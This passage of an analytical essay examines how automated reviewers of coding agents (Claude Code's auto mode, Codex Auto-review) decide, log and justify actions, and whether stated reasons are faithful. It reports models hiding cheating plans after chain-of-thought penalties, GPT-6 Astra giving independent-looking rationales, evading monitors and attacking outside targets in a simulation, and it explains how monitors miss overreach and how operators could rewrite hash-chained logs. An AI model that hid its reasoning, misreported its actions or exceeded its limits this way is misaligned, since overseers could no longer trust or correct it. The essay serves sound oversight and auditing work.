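- Rebuttal: unless the job belongs to someone else.

Both grounds are true, so checking the facts would reveal nothing wrong. The weak part is the warrant, which an ordinary rationale would probably leave out. Once it is written down, an auditor can ask how often the job with the closest name is the right one. From the rebuttal, the auditor also knows to look up who owns the job. Anthropic's reviewer blocks the deletion for much the same reason, since the target may not be what the user intended and could belong to someone else.

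Toulmin's scheme has two limits as a log format. Anyone can ask for support for a warrant (Toulmin called this backing), and then for support for that support, so a record has to stop somewhere, most sensibly at a named version of the standard. The scheme also has no procedure for deciding which of two conflicting considerations takes priority, but the ranking of tiers does. It makes sense to combine answers using the tiers and to write out a warrant only where an answer requires interpretation, as answers about authorisation usually do.

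### How auto mode reaches a verdict

Claude Code sends only some actions to its automated reviewer. It first applies the fixed permission rules described earlier. It then automatically allows read-only actions and edits to files in the working folder, with a few exceptions, and sends nearly everything else to the reviewer. When auto mode starts, the software also suspends broad permissions such as "run any command", because they would let the most dangerous commands skip the review and Anthropic found that many users had set them up for convenience.

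The review has two stages. The first is a quick filter that outputs a single token, yes or no, and is told to "err on the side of blocking". If it flags the action, a reasoning stage receives the same material with a different final instruction and writes a chain of thought before deciding. The instructions shared by both stages resemble the typed steps above. The reviewer first works out what the action would really do, so if the agent writes a script and runs it, the reviewer judges the script's contents. It then checks the block rules, the exceptions and finally what the user asked for.

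The reviewer receives the user's messages, the agent's tool calls and the project's instruction file. Anthropic withholds the agent's own prose and also the results of tool calls, because a file or web page could contain hostile instructions. Without those results, if the user never mentioned job abc123, the reviewer can't tell whether the agent found that ID in a search or made it up. When Anthropic added the agent's prose and the tool results, the reviewer became worse at catching overreach. When the reviewer saw only the tool calls, it missed the fewest dangerous actions but blocked things that users had plainly requested.

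Anthropic has since given the reviewer a little more evidence. Before a command that would discard unsaved work, Claude Code now runs its own check for such work and reports the result to the reviewer.

Users can add to the standard during a session, for example by saying "don't push". The reviewer treats this as a block until the user lifts it, and the agent cannot lift it by deciding that some condition has been met. Anthropic explains that the software doesn't store the instruction as a rule. The reviewer finds it by rereading the conversation, so it can be lost when the software shortens a long session. An auditor who looked only at the saved settings would therefore judge the action by an incomplete standard.

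Auto mode has changed in other ways since the engineering post of March 2026. The reviewer ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6 at the time, and the default is now Claude Sonnet 5. In many sessions, Anthropic's servers now review the action as part of the agent's own model request, so Claude Code doesn't send a separate one. From version 2.1.283, interactive terminal sessions start in auto mode on every plan, with exceptions such as organisations that use Anthropic's configuration for health data. The error rates below are for the March version and may not describe the current one.

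### Counting errors by step

Anthropic tested the reviewer on three sets of actions:

| Test set | Quick filter alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 real tool calls by employees: harmless calls blocked | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| 52 real overreaching actions: let through | 6.6% | 17% |
| 1,000 synthetic attempts to send data out: let through | 1.8% | 5.7% |

Anthropic calls the 17% "the honest number". It represents about nine of 52 actions, and with so few cases, a standard 95% interval runs from roughly 9% to 30%. The test also includes only actions that an employee refused or that somebody flagged later, so it leaves out overreach that nobody noticed.

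An auditor can't tell what to fix from an overall error rate. With step-level records, the auditor can find the first step with a wrong answer in each wrong verdict and count how often each step comes up. Anthropic's account of its misses is an informal version of this count. In most of the misses it examined, the reviewer correctly identified the danger, such as the force-push or the deletion, but wrongly accepted something the user had said, or an earlier approval of a similar action, as consent. In the table of typed steps, the error would be in the row on authorisation, with the rows on effect and rule correct.

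The finding suggests that teaching the reviewer more about dangerous commands would do little good. Anthropic tried to improve the consent step by rewording the instructions, but found no change whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks. For consent to count, its current documentation requires the user to name both the action and whatever makes it dangerous, such as the branch that a force-push would overwrite. The approval normally covers one action.

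Nearly two in five of the missed overreaching actions have no written reasoning that someone could sort by step. In the table, the quick filter alone let through 6.6% of overreaching actions, and the two stages together let through 17%, so about 10 of those 17 percentage points are actions that the quick filter flagged and the reasoning stage then cleared. Only those misses have written reasoning. Anthropic doesn't explain how it examined the others. If the "majority" rests mainly on misses with written reasoning, other kinds of error may be more common than the count suggests.

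### What auto mode writes down

Much of this reasoning never reaches a company's log. When the reviewer blocks an action, the agent receives a reason, but Anthropic notes that in most sessions this is now only the name of the rule, such as "Data Exfiltration", with no written explanation. The user can see a list of denied actions inside the program, and an administrator can set up a small script to capture the exact input of each denied action.

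The log that Claude Code exports records even less. Anthropic's *Monitoring* shows that it leaves out the text of users' requests by default, so an auditor can't check the step where most of the examined misses occurred. The log does record when a session enters or leaves auto mode, which gives a reader some idea of who was judging.

The documentation for Cowork, an agent in Anthropic's desktop app, describes two newer fields, one for the reviewer's verdict and one for the name of the rule. The verdict can be "allow", "block", "no_verdict" (the check ran but gave no usable answer) or "unavailable" (the check could not run or finish). Cowork denies the action in the last two cases. Claude Code presumably logs these fields too, since Cowork's documentation refers to Claude Code's documentation for the details.

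These values are more useful than a plain "reject" because they help an auditor tell a refusal from a technical failure, although a check that fails partway can also end as "block". The rule's name appears only if an administrator has chosen to export tool details, so by default a company learns that the reviewer blocked something but not under which rule. None of the documented fields records an exception or what the reviewer took to be the user's permission.

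### Approvals without reasons

In the test on 10,000 ordinary calls, the quick filter cleared about 9,150, and the reasoning stage cleared about 810 of those the filter had flagged. About 92% of the approvals therefore had no recorded reasoning. This figure excludes all the actions that skip the reviewer in everyday use.

There is a good case for recording reasons less often for approvals than for blocks, since nobody would learn much from thousands of paragraphs on why it was safe to run a project's tests. But the dangerous mistakes are all approvals. A user may complain about a wrongly blocked action, while a wrongly approved one may go unnoticed and is also less likely to have recorded reasons.

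A company could narrow the gap without generating reasons for every decision. The record could name the stage that made the decision and keep the reviewer's input, along with the versions of its model and instructions. An auditor could then run the reasoning stage on a random sample of the filter's approvals. This is feasible because the two stages receive the same input, apart from the final instruction. The results would show how often the filter cleared something that the reasoning stage would have stopped, though not why the filter had answered "no".

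When a fixed rule approves an action, one written reason can serve every case. OpenAI (2026) describes how it runs its own programming agent, Codex, and prints rules that each have a "justification" field. One rule allows the agent to view pull requests, with the justification that this is read-only inspection. A log entry could supply the reason for each approval by citing the rule and its version, provided the command did only what the rule's author expected.

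### How Codex's Auto-review differs

OpenAI released a comparable reviewer in April 2026. Codex normally runs in a sandbox that limits which files it can change and whether it can use the network, and it has to ask for approval to go beyond those limits. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026) describe in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* how a separate agent now answers these requests in place of the user. They argue that the reviewer should be separate because the main agent is under pressure to finish its task and may treat the need for approval as another obstacle.

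OpenAI's reviewer receives more than Claude Code's does. *Auto-review* lists the user's messages, the relevant tool calls with their outputs, the updates that the main agent has shown the user and the exact request. The reviewer doesn't receive the hidden chain of thought. It can also look things up without changing anything, though it rarely does. It can therefore check where a job number came from, which Anthropic's reviewer can't, but the agent's framing and the tool outputs can also influence it. OpenAI and Anthropic have each tested their own design on their own cases, so their results don't show which choice is better.

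The reviewer returns a decision and a rationale. Vaughan (2026), in *Guardian Output Schema and Enterprise Compliance Audit Trails in Codex CLI*, an independent developer's description of the software as of April, lists four fields:

| Field | Possible values |
|---|---|
| Status | in progress, approved, denied, aborted |
| Risk level | low, medium, high, critical |
| User authorisation | unknown, low, medium, high |
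| Rationale | free text |

These steps are typed but rather coarse. Vaughan (2026) explains in *Codex CLI Auto-Review Internals* that the policy linking them also has rules and exceptions. The reviewer denies critical actions whatever the user wants. High-risk actions can go ahead only if the user has given sufficient authorisation and no rule forbids them. Low- and medium-risk actions can go ahead if the policy allows them. A program could therefore identify an approval marked "critical" as a mistake without reading its rationale. An approval marked "high risk, medium authorisation" is harder to assess because the reader has to know what "medium" covers. Only the status is compulsory, so a valid result may omit both the steps and the reasons.

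After a denial, Codex passes the rationale to the main agent, which has to find a materially safer approach or stop and ask. After a timeout, Codex tells the agent that the timeout alone doesn't prove the action unsafe. A user can approve a denied action, but the approval covers only one retry of that exact action. The reviewer then judges the action again with the user's decision as part of the evidence, and can still deny it.

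Trębacz and colleagues give an illustrative snapshot of 10,000 actions inside OpenAI. Of these, 9,280 (about 93%) ran without review inside the sandbox, which limited the harm they could do. The reviewer considered the other 720 and denied seven. The agent found a safer way to continue in four of those cases and stopped to ask the user in three. There may be a rationale even for the actions the reviewer approved, whereas there is none for those that auto mode's quick filter clears.

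OpenAI also measured recall, the share of dangerous actions that the reviewer stopped. Recall was 90.3% on synthetic cases of overreach and 99.3% on synthetic cases where planted instructions tried to make the agent run hostile code or leak data. Adding cases of deletion and tampering lowered the second figure to 90.2%, though Trębacz and colleagues consider most of these extra misses too minor to matter, and researchers often agreed. Recall was 96.1% on the hard version of a test called MonitoringBench, where stopping any action in a run counts as success. The reviewer also approved 99.1% of the real requests that users had approved.

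OpenAI's cases were synthetic and Anthropic's were real, and nobody has run both reviewers on the same set, so the 90.3% and Anthropic's 17% miss rate don't show that Auto-review is better at catching overreach. OpenAI's figures come from a version that ran on GPT-5.4 Thinking with a low reasoning setting. OpenAI's documentation from May describes the same basic design but gives no new error rates.

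OpenAI lists users' prompts, approval decisions, tool results and blocked network requests among the events that Codex can export. Vaughan (2026) reports in *Codex CLI OpenTelemetry Observability* that the exported decision contains the tool's name, whether the call went ahead and whether the decision came from settings or a user, and that the software hides the text of prompts by default. The reviewer's reasoning is stored separately, in review transcripts that Codex saves by default in a folder on the user's computer, so a company that wants the reasons as well as the decisions may have to collect those files.

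OpenAI and Anthropic both warn against relying on these reviewers too heavily. Anthropic cautions that auto mode "does not guarantee safety" and shouldn't replace review of sensitive operations. OpenAI's testers found that Auto-review sometimes approved commands it shouldn't have. Trębacz and colleagues don't expect such reviewers ever to give firm guarantees. They also don't offer theirs as protection against a model that deliberately hides its aims, since it could make a harmful request look ordinary or do its damage inside the sandbox.

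### Whether structure improves the judge

Typed steps make a verdict easier to check, but recent experiments show mixed results on whether they also make it more accurate. None of these experiments tested reviewers of agents' actions, so the results apply only loosely to such reviewers.

*Understanding Moral Reasoning Trajectories in Large Language Models* (Huang, Kwak and An, 2026) tested structured reasoning most directly. The study gave six OpenAI models 100 moral scenarios. In the structured version, the model had to fill in four steps before answering: the key moral issue, the intentions and context, the view from several perspectives, and an overall judgment. In the other version, it answered freely. Some runs also required the model to reason within a single ethical theory.

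| | Any ethical theory | One theory imposed |
|---|---|---|
| Four structured steps | 60.8% correct | 53.4% |
| Free-form answer | 53.8% | 54.0% |

Structure added seven points when the models could draw on any theory and nothing when they had to use a single one. The second result may not apply to a justification record, even though the record also uses one named standard. The correct answers in these tests mostly reflect ordinary moral opinion, which doesn't follow any single theory, so it isn't surprising that imposing one made the models less accurate. When a reviewer applies a company's policy, the policy itself determines the right answer. The result does suggest that the choice of questions in a structured form matters, and that leaving out a relevant consideration can cancel the benefit of having steps.

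Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility*, tested whether the reasons should come before or after the verdict. They had two fairly small models judge answers to medical and scientific questions against a rubric, a list of criteria that a good answer should meet. The models wrote a critique then a verdict, a verdict then a critique, or only a verdict. Putting the verdict before the critique gave the highest accuracy in five of eight settings. In seven of the eight, it also produced critiques that supported the verdict more often than putting the critique first did. Verdicts without a critique were the most repeatable when a model judged the same question several times.

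The experiment isn't enough to conclude that automated reviewers should decide first and explain later. The answers treated as correct came from a majority vote of three larger models, not from people. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a weak judge may write a poor critique and then be misled by it, which would matter less for a stronger model. Putting the verdict first also made the judges more likely to answer that a criterion was met, whether or not it was. If a reviewer deciding whether the user authorised an action shifted the same way, it would approve dangerous actions more often. Every condition used a rubric, so the experiment can't show whether rubrics themselves help.

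The same study gives some evidence on whether a step should have a yes-or-no answer or a grade. When the judges gave a score from 0 to 10, their verdicts were more stable in seven of eight settings, but their critiques supported the verdict less often, also in seven of eight. Codex's graded field for user authorisation may involve a similar trade-off.

*Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) provides evidence for having a judge reason before it gives a verdict. It tested whether a model that scores two answers separately also prefers the higher-scoring one when it compares them side by side. Telling the models to skip the explanation generally made the two methods agree less often on easy items. On hard items, agreement often fell sharply for weaker models but stayed level or rose slightly for a few of the strongest. This is compatible with the finding that bare verdicts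 are the most repeatable, because a judge can answer one form of a question the same way every time and still answer another form differently.

Auto mode allows a rough comparison of decisions made with and without reasoning, because its two stages receive the same material. Adding reasoning cut wrongly blocked calls from 8.5% to 0.4% but more than doubled the share of overreaching actions that got through. However, the quick filter had instructions to lean towards blocking, so the figures reflect differences in both reasoning and caution.

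When an AI judge chooses the better of two answers, a common shortcut is to read its verdict from the first token it would produce. Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026), in *The First Token Is Not the Verdict*, found that three models from the Qwen3 family didn't begin with a verdict on 12% to 49% of the pairs. Forcing a verdict in those cases mostly returned whichever answer came first. Swapping the order of the answers flipped the forced verdict 89.7% of the time, compared with 47.5% when the model finished writing. Overall accuracy changed by less than one point in seven of ten conditions, so a company that monitored only accuracy would not notice the problem.

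Auto mode's filter may not have this problem, since two other models in the study almost always began with a verdict and the filter answers yes or no about one action. Villuri and colleagues recommend measuring how often a judge leads with its verdict, an easy test that needs no correct answers to compare against. They also found that some judges opened with one verdict and then reasoned their way to the other, on up to 5.5% of pairs. A log that kept only the first token would record the wrong verdict in those cases.

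Whether the model gives its reasons before or after the verdict also affects how strong they are as evidence. A critique written afterward can support the verdict well just because the model wrote it to fit a verdict it had already given. Zhang and colleagues measured how well the two texts fit together, and they can fit well even if the model reached the verdict for some other reason.

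## Whether the recorded reasons are the real ones

Grounds can support a verdict without having produced it, so a reader who sees that the grounds in entry 0412 support the verdict may be wrong to conclude that they are why the reviewer reached it. Researchers use "faithfulness" to mean the degree to which the stated reasons are the ones that produced the verdict.

An auditor can check support from the record alone, by reading rule 4, the command and the user's request and seeing whether the verdict follows. Checking faithfulness requires experiments on the model, because the entry would read the same if the reviewer had blocked the command merely for containing the word "delete" and then looked for a rule to cite.

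Much oversight depends only on whether the recorded reasons support the decision. A developer can establish that the deletion broke company policy, and a loan applicant can show that the bank's policy doesn't justify a refusal, without knowing what went on inside the model.

Whether the recorded reasons are the real ones matters when the standard forbids a particular reason, such as the applicant's race, or when somebody wants to repair the judge or predict its next decision. For example, a judge may decide on a verdict first and then fill in the row on authorisation to suit it. A count of errors by step may then show errors in that row, but rewriting the instructions about authorisation may not fix them.

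Part of the problem goes away when a program works out the verdict from typed answers, as it could in the force-push example, because those answers then determine the verdict. But the model still supplies each answer, and its reason for answering "no" on authorisation may not be the one in the note beside it.

### Adding a factor that should not matter

Researchers usually test faithfulness by adding a factor that should make no difference, then checking whether the verdict changes and whether the stated reasons mention the factor. The factor is often a hint at the answer to an exam question, so the method is called a "hint test".

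The same method works on an automated reviewer. Anthropic found that its reviewer sometimes treated an earlier approval of a similar action as consent to a new one. Under rule 4, an earlier approval is irrelevant. A company could test for this mistake as follows (the counts are invented):

1. Run the reviewer 50 times on the branch deletion and count the approvals. Say there are 2.
2. Add a line showing that the user approved a similar deletion yesterday, change nothing else, and run the reviewer another 50 times. Say there are now 20 approvals.
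3. Read the reasons for those 20 approvals and count how many mention yesterday's approval. Say 3 do.

About two of the 20 approvals would probably have happened anyway, so the added line accounts for roughly 18. At most three of those mention it. The other 15 or so give reasons that may sound sensible, such as the age of the branches, and someone reading one of them in the log couldn't tell that an irrelevant line had changed the decision.

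Turpin and colleagues ran early tests of this kind on GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023). In one, they arranged the worked examples in the prompt so that the right answer was always "(A)". Misleading cues lowered accuracy by as much as 36 percentage points across 13 reasoning tasks, and the models wrote plausible arguments for the wrong answers without mentioning the cues. Anthropic later tested models that reason at length before they answer, in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). When Claude 3.7 Sonnet used a hint, it mentioned the hint 25% of the time on average, compared with 39% for DeepSeek's R1.

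A low score doesn't prove that the stated reasons are false. A hint can lead a model to consider an answer that it then accepts for the reasons it gives, so its account is incomplete but true. A high score covers only the factors that the testers thought to add. A company that tests for the effect of earlier approvals, for example, doesn't learn whether the language a user writes in affects the verdict.

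### What OpenAI found in GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI includes hint tests in a broader measurement of monitorability, which its *Evaluating chain of thought monitorability* defines as a monitor's ability to predict properties of interest about an agent's behaviour. The monitor is typically a second model that reads the first one's chain of thought. Monitorability is a less strict measure than faithfulness, because a monitor can sometimes infer a reason from clues that the model never presents as its reason. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), the company measures monitorability both during training and before deployment.

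The December 2025 results were fairly reassuring. Models that reasoned for longer tended to be easier to monitor. Reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for good results, did not appear to reduce monitorability meaningfully at the scale then in use. But OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published on 3 September with the release of GPT-6 Astra, reported that Astra was less monitorable than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra was less likely to include incriminating information in its chain of thought, and OpenAI concluded that auditors need techniques beyond reading it.

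OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes one group of tests in which the company makes a controlled change to the agent's situation, such as adding a hint, and a monitor has to work out whether the change influenced the answer. The score combines how often the monitor spots a real influence with how often it correctly reports that there was none, so a monitor can't score well by always reporting an influence.

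At most lengths of reasoning, the monitor did worse with Astra's chain of thought than with Sol's. Most of the gap arose because Astra's chains of thought were shorter, were more often empty or nearly empty, and often left out evidence the monitor needed. The gap narrowed when Astra wrote more.

In two tests, a gap remained even between longer chains of thought of similar length. One test concerned destructive actions, and the other used health questions and, judging by its name, varied the patient's opinion. In both, the change shifted Astra's answers overall, but the chain of thought contained what OpenAI calls an "independent-looking rationale", much like the 15 approvals in the invented example. On the health questions, however, Astra's final answers cited the added factor more often than Sol's did, so a company that kept only the chain of thought could miss a reason that the final answer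 disclosed.

Wording affected the scores too. When Astra found a workaround on an impossible coding task, it often described the workaround as ordinary reorganisation of the code, while Sol more openly described bypassing the constraint. OpenAI doesn't consider Astra's wording necessarily deliberate. Some apparent failures were faults in the tests. In one test about asking users for confirmation, the model sometimes relied on an approval in a later message that the monitor couldn't see.

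How far anyone can trust a chain of thought depends partly on controllability, the model's ability to shape that text on request. Earlier in 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good* presented the weakness of this ability as good news. Among chains of thought between 750 and 1,250 tokens long, Astra followed such requests in 60.9% of cases, compared with 16.1% for Sol and 1.7% for GPT-5.5 Thinking. When asked to think about anything except the question, Astra wrote about sunlight on a wooden desk and a ceramic mug, then answered the question correctly.

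The other measurement is how much a model can do without writing any reasoning. Astra can do much more this way than earlier models. Tests by the UK government's AI Security Institute suggest that the length of task it can manage without written reasoning may have grown about tenfold.

For an automated reviewer, this second change is probably the more serious one. When instructed to evade its monitors, Astra sometimes succeeded, but apparently not on tasks it could complete only by reasoning in writing. So on a hard problem, some of the real reasoning should appear in the text. But deciding whether "clean up old branches" names a server is easy. A capable model could decide before writing anything, and the rationale it wrote afterward would play no part in the verdict.

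OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) concludes that the trend will continue, and that more intelligent models will become harder to monitor through their chains of thought. Wang, Low and colleagues used these two measurements as stand-ins for monitorability, though they call both imperfect. Base models that predict text better can do more without written reasoning, as can models with certain changes in architecture. Reinforcement learning and training on text written by other models can increase controllability.

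OpenAI's December 2025 work offers two partial remedies. It found that a smaller model that reasons for longer can match a larger one that reasons briefly, and that the smaller model is easier to monitor, although it uses more computing power. It also found that asking the model follow-up questions, and monitoring its reasoning as it answers, gives the monitor more information. A company could try both on its reviewer, as long as the log dates the follow-up answers as later entries.

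### Changing a recorded ground and running the judge again

An auditor can use the hint test to look for reasons missing from the record. To check the recorded reasons, the auditor can change one recorded ground, run the judge again and see whether the verdict changes. If the reviewer blocked the branch deletion because of the request's content, a suitably different request should produce a different verdict.

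Suppose the reviewer in entry 0412 had listed a third ground, that nobody could undo the deletion, although rule 4 doesn't mention this. The auditor uses the same model with the same instructions, and runs each version of the case 50 times because a language model may answer the same question differently each time. These counts are invented:

| What the auditor changes | Blocks out of 50 |
|---|---|
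| Nothing | 49 |
| The request now names the three branches | 4 |
| The command now deletes only local branches | 6 |
| The server now keeps deleted branches for 30 days | 48 |
| One branch now has a different colleague as its author | 49 |

The wording of the request and the place of the deletion clearly affect the verdict. Whether anyone could undo the deletion had no detectable effect, so the reviewer listed a reason that probably played no part. The last row is a control, which shows that changing something in the case doesn't by itself change the verdict. Detecting smaller differences takes more runs, because chance alone would produce a gap at least as large as the one between 49 and 44 about one time in nine.

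Altering a ground is better than deleting it. If the auditor removed the request, a cautious reviewer would still block the command for lack of permission. The auditor might then wrongly conclude that the wording of the request made no difference.

The UK AI Security Institute ran a comparable experiment on Astra, this time testing the agent's own conduct. Astra had to solve difficult cybersecurity challenges in a simulation where it appeared to have internet access. When the instructions didn't specify whether it was allowed to use the internet, Astra attacked outside targets in 60 of 499 runs. Ruling out the internet more explicitly reduced that to 2 of 500.

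Astra's chain of thought would have been a poor indicator of that effect. In a subset of runs more likely to produce attacks on outside targets, it considered the limits every time but often exceeded them anyway, so a consideration can appear in the reasoning without deciding the outcome. Astra also often considered that the environment might be simulated, and the institute doesn't yet know how much this influenced its actions.

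Changing one ground at a time fails when several grounds would each be enough. Add a rule 7 that forbids the agent to delete any protected branch, and suppose that `feature/login` is protected. The invented counts might now be:

| Blocks out of 50 | `feature/login` protected | No branch protected |
|---|---|---|
| Request names no branch | 50 | 49 |
| Request names the three branches | 49 | 4 |

The case starts in the top left. If the auditor changes only the request or only the protection, the reviewer still blocks, so it looks as if neither ground mattered. The count falls only when the auditor changes both.

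The auditor needs 2ⁿ versions of the case to test every combination of n grounds, so three grounds need eight versions and ten need 1,024. At 50 runs per version, ten grounds need 51,200 runs, which might be worthwhile for one important dispute but not for every command an agent runs. Typed steps reduce the work because the formula that combines the answers shows in advance which answers could each produce a block.

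Even a clear result describes only how the model tends to behave on these facts, so it can't establish what happened in the original run at 14:32. The test also requires the company to have kept the reviewer's full input and to still have access to the same version of the model.

### Reading the model's internal activity

Researchers with access to a model's internals can also examine its activations, the numbers it computes at each layer as it processes text. A probe is a small classifier trained to detect one kind of information in those numbers.

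Huang and colleagues, whose experiment on structured reasoning appeared earlier, also built probes for two open models, Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen2.5-72B. A third model estimated how much each of five ethical theories contributed to each written step, and the probes predicted this mix from the open models' activations. By a standard measure of the distance between two distributions, the probes' errors were 16.8% to 22.2% smaller than those of a baseline that predicted each step's typical mix. This suggests that the written steps are somewhat connected to what the model computes, but the improvement is modest, and a probe can't show that the model uses the information detected in its activations.

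An intervention can test whether the recorded reasons are the real ones. *Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models* (Liga, Yu and Magnini, 2026) studied 14 open models with 1 to 14 billion parameters, using 227 pairs of short phrases. The phrases in each pair differed by a few words, such as comforting a crying child and mocking one. Some pairs differed morally, while others differed in prudence, etiquette, taste or the quality of evidence, or only in how good a thing or situation was. Five people checked the pairs without knowing the expected results.

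Attention heads are model components that bring in information from earlier words. The experimenters copied the output of individual heads from one phrase of a pair to the other and measured how much the model's answer changed. The heads that changed moral verdicts accounted for about the same share of the effect on verdicts about manners or prudence. In a separate set of 400 scenarios, disabling ten of these heads removed 37% to 39% of the difference between acceptable and unacceptable cases, compared with 1% to 3% for ten random heads.

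The models could nevertheless identify which standard applied. After five examples, 81% to 92% of the time, they gave the highest probability to the standard that the human raters had chosen. But when Liga and colleagues removed or replaced the internal signal for the moral standard in eight of the models, the moral verdicts weakened by only 2% to 11% in seven of them.

If automated reviewers work in a similar way, a reviewer could name the right rule in its record even though its internal representation of that rule had little influence on the verdict. It is very uncertain whether they do, because the models in the study completed short phrases, wrote no reasoning, and did not apply a company's policy.

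Labels on internal activity need similar caution. Dasdan, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Frame-Conditioned Moral Computation in Llama 3.1-8B-Instruct*, gave one small model 54 moral prompts and recorded which neurons the Transluce platform listed as active and the platform's machine-written description of each. About 5% of the listed neurons had descriptions related to ethics. On variants of the trolley problem, in which someone can sacrifice one person to save five, the highest-ranked of these neurons was typically third on the list, compared with ninth on the other prompts.

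Dasdan and colleagues explicitly make no causal claim, so a figure like this in a log would not show that the model had considered ethics. A small share of labelled neurons could strongly affect the verdict, and a neuron could rank highly without affecting it at all.

A developer could already log a probe's score for each decision, along with the verdict and the probe's version. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that OpenAI already uses activation probes as its first layer of monitoring, before other models examine the agent's reasoning and tool use. The score would show that the model's activations matched a certain pattern, but not which ground produced the verdict. Interventions come closer to identifying that ground, but they need carefully matched inputs and repeated runs, so they aren't practical for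 every decision. A company that rents a model over the internet usually can't see its activations.

### Rewarding reasons that look good

Training can make stated reasons less informative. Suppose a company trains its reviewer using a grader, another model that scores how careful each rationale sounds. The reviewer can get a higher score by judging more carefully, or by writing more careful-sounding reasons for the same judgments. The grader sees only the text, so its scores don't distinguish between the two. If the writing is easier to improve than the judging, training will mostly improve the writing, and the rationales in the log will read better but reveal less about how the reviewer reached its judgments.

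OpenAI's researchers similarly found in *CoT Monitoring* (2025) that when they penalised a model for writing about its plans to cheat on programming tasks, it eventually learned to leave out the plans and keep cheating.

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, sets out guidelines meant to prevent problems like this. One is that automated graders should not be able to see a model's step-by-step reasoning, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. The guidelines cover reinforcement learning but not deployment.

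The practice is easy to break by accident. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* describes a technical error at Anthropic that exposed about 8% of chains of thought to the system that calculates rewards. The error affected Claude Mythos, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, and went unnoticed for a long time. An earlier error had exposed a much smaller number in Opus 4.6. These incidents don't show how much the models' reasoning changed as a result, if at all.

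Following the practice may not be enough either. OpenAI is fairly confident that no significant grading pressure acted directly on Astra's chain of thought, yet Astra became better at controlling it during reinforcement learning. The company is still investigating why.

The practice protects the chain of thought but not the rationale that a reviewer returns. The rationale is part of the reviewer's output, which graders commonly score, so training may put the most pressure to look good on the text most likely to enter the log. People can create the same pressure without training by rewriting the reviewer's instructions until the compliance department likes the rationales.

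It would be safer to score the reviewer's verdicts against cases with known answers and leave the rationales out of the score. Auto mode hides the agent's prose from its reviewer, but that doesn't address this problem, which concerns the reviewer's own prose.

### Holding a judge to its stated reasons

Recorded reasons are useful even if nobody can prove that they are the real ones, because a stated reason commits the reviewer to a standard, whatever produced the verdict. If the reviewer blocks a deletion from the server because the request names neither the server nor the item, it should also block the next deletion request that omits both, unless an exception applies. An auditor can search the log for cases where it didn't, without access to the model.

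The same comparison can sometimes expose an unstated reason. Suppose a bank refuses a Black applicant because she has been in her job for less than two years. To apply that reason consistently, the bank would have to refuse White applicants with equally short employment too. If the records show that it lent to 40 of 50 such White applicants but only 5 of 50 such Black applicants, length of employment can't explain the difference. The auditor would still have to rule out other grounds, such as income, before concluding that race explains it.

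This comparison works best when the reasons are precise. "User authorisation: medium" commits a reviewer to very little, because the phrase doesn't determine whether the next request is medium or low. A judge with a large stock of vague reasons can find one to fit almost any verdict. The comparison also needs the facts behind both approvals and refusals, so a log that describes only blocked actions is of little use for it.

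Appeals judges rely on the same kind of commitment when they review a trial court's opinion without asking what really moved the trial judge. But a trial judge knows that lawyers may quote the opinion back in a later case. An automated reviewer normally starts each review with no memory of its earlier reasons, so the company has to compare the records itself and correct the reviewer when the records conflict.

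## Keeping the record intact, complete and tied to what happened

Comparing a reviewer's records only works if they are the ones the reviewer produced and none is missing. The operator (the company that runs the agent) usually stores the log too, and may have a motive to change entries after an incident. A log has integrity if nobody has altered its entries since the software wrote them. It is complete if every event that should have an entry has one. The usual protection, a hash chain, helps a fair amount with integrity but does not help with completeness.

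### A chain of three entries

In a hash chain, every entry contains the hash of the entry before it. *aiAuthZ* (2026), a design for controlling what agents may do, numbers the entries and computes each one's hash from the previous hash, the number and the content. If H is the hash function, then:

> hashₙ = H(hashₙ₋₁, n, contentₙ)

Here is a short log with invented hashes (real ones are much longer). The first entry has no predecessor, so it uses a fixed starting value.

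| Number | Content | Previous hash | Own hash |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Blocked: delete branches on the server | 0000 | 7a1c |
| 2 | Approved: force-push over `feature/search` | 7a1c | e05b |
| 3 | Approved: run the project's tests | e05b | 39d4 |

Suppose the force-push destroyed a colleague's work, and the operator changes "Approved" to "Blocked" in entry 2. Anyone who recomputes that entry's hash will now get, say, b8f2 instead of e05b. If the operator replaces the stored hash with b8f2, entry 3 no longer matches, because it still contains e05b. To hide the edit, the operator has to redo entry 3 and every entry after it.

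Unfortunately, redoing them is easy, because the formula is public. The operator could even remove entry 2 altogether, renumber the last entry and compute its hash again:

| Number | Content | Previous hash | Own hash |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Blocked: delete branches on the server | 0000 | 7a1c |
| 2 | Approved: run the project's tests | 7a1c | c46e |

This chain passes every check that the original passed. Cutting entries off the end takes even less work. *BioFirewall* (2026), which describes a screening system for agents that design genetic sequences, points out that the beginning of a valid chain is itself a valid chain, so a shortened log looks like one that was always short. Computing the hashes with a secret key would stop an intruder who can write to the log but doesn't have the key, though not an operator who has it.

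### What an outside checkpoint adds

Suppose that every evening an outside party, called a witness, stores a checkpoint consisting of the number of entries and the latest hash. For the original log, the checkpoint is "3 entries, 39d4". The rebuilt log has two entries and ends in c46e, so anyone who compares it with the checkpoint will see something is wrong. The witness doesn't need to read the entries, which may be confidential.

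The witness has to be independent of the operator, because a witness the operator runs itself proves nothing to the operator's customers. Brian Kuan, who wrote an open-source logging package for agents, argues this forcefully in Help Net Security's *Halo-record*. He is right, though he has an interest in the point because he plans to fund his work by running a witness service.

If the operator deletes an entry in the afternoon, the evening checkpoint will confirm the shorter log, so frequent checkpoints are better. A dishonest operator could also keep two versions of the log and show them to different people. *NovaFabric* (2026), another logging system for agents, therefore requires several independent witnesses to sign each checkpoint before anyone accepts it. Starting late is also a problem because, as Nian and colleagues note, signing an old log can't show that nobody changed it before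 the signature.

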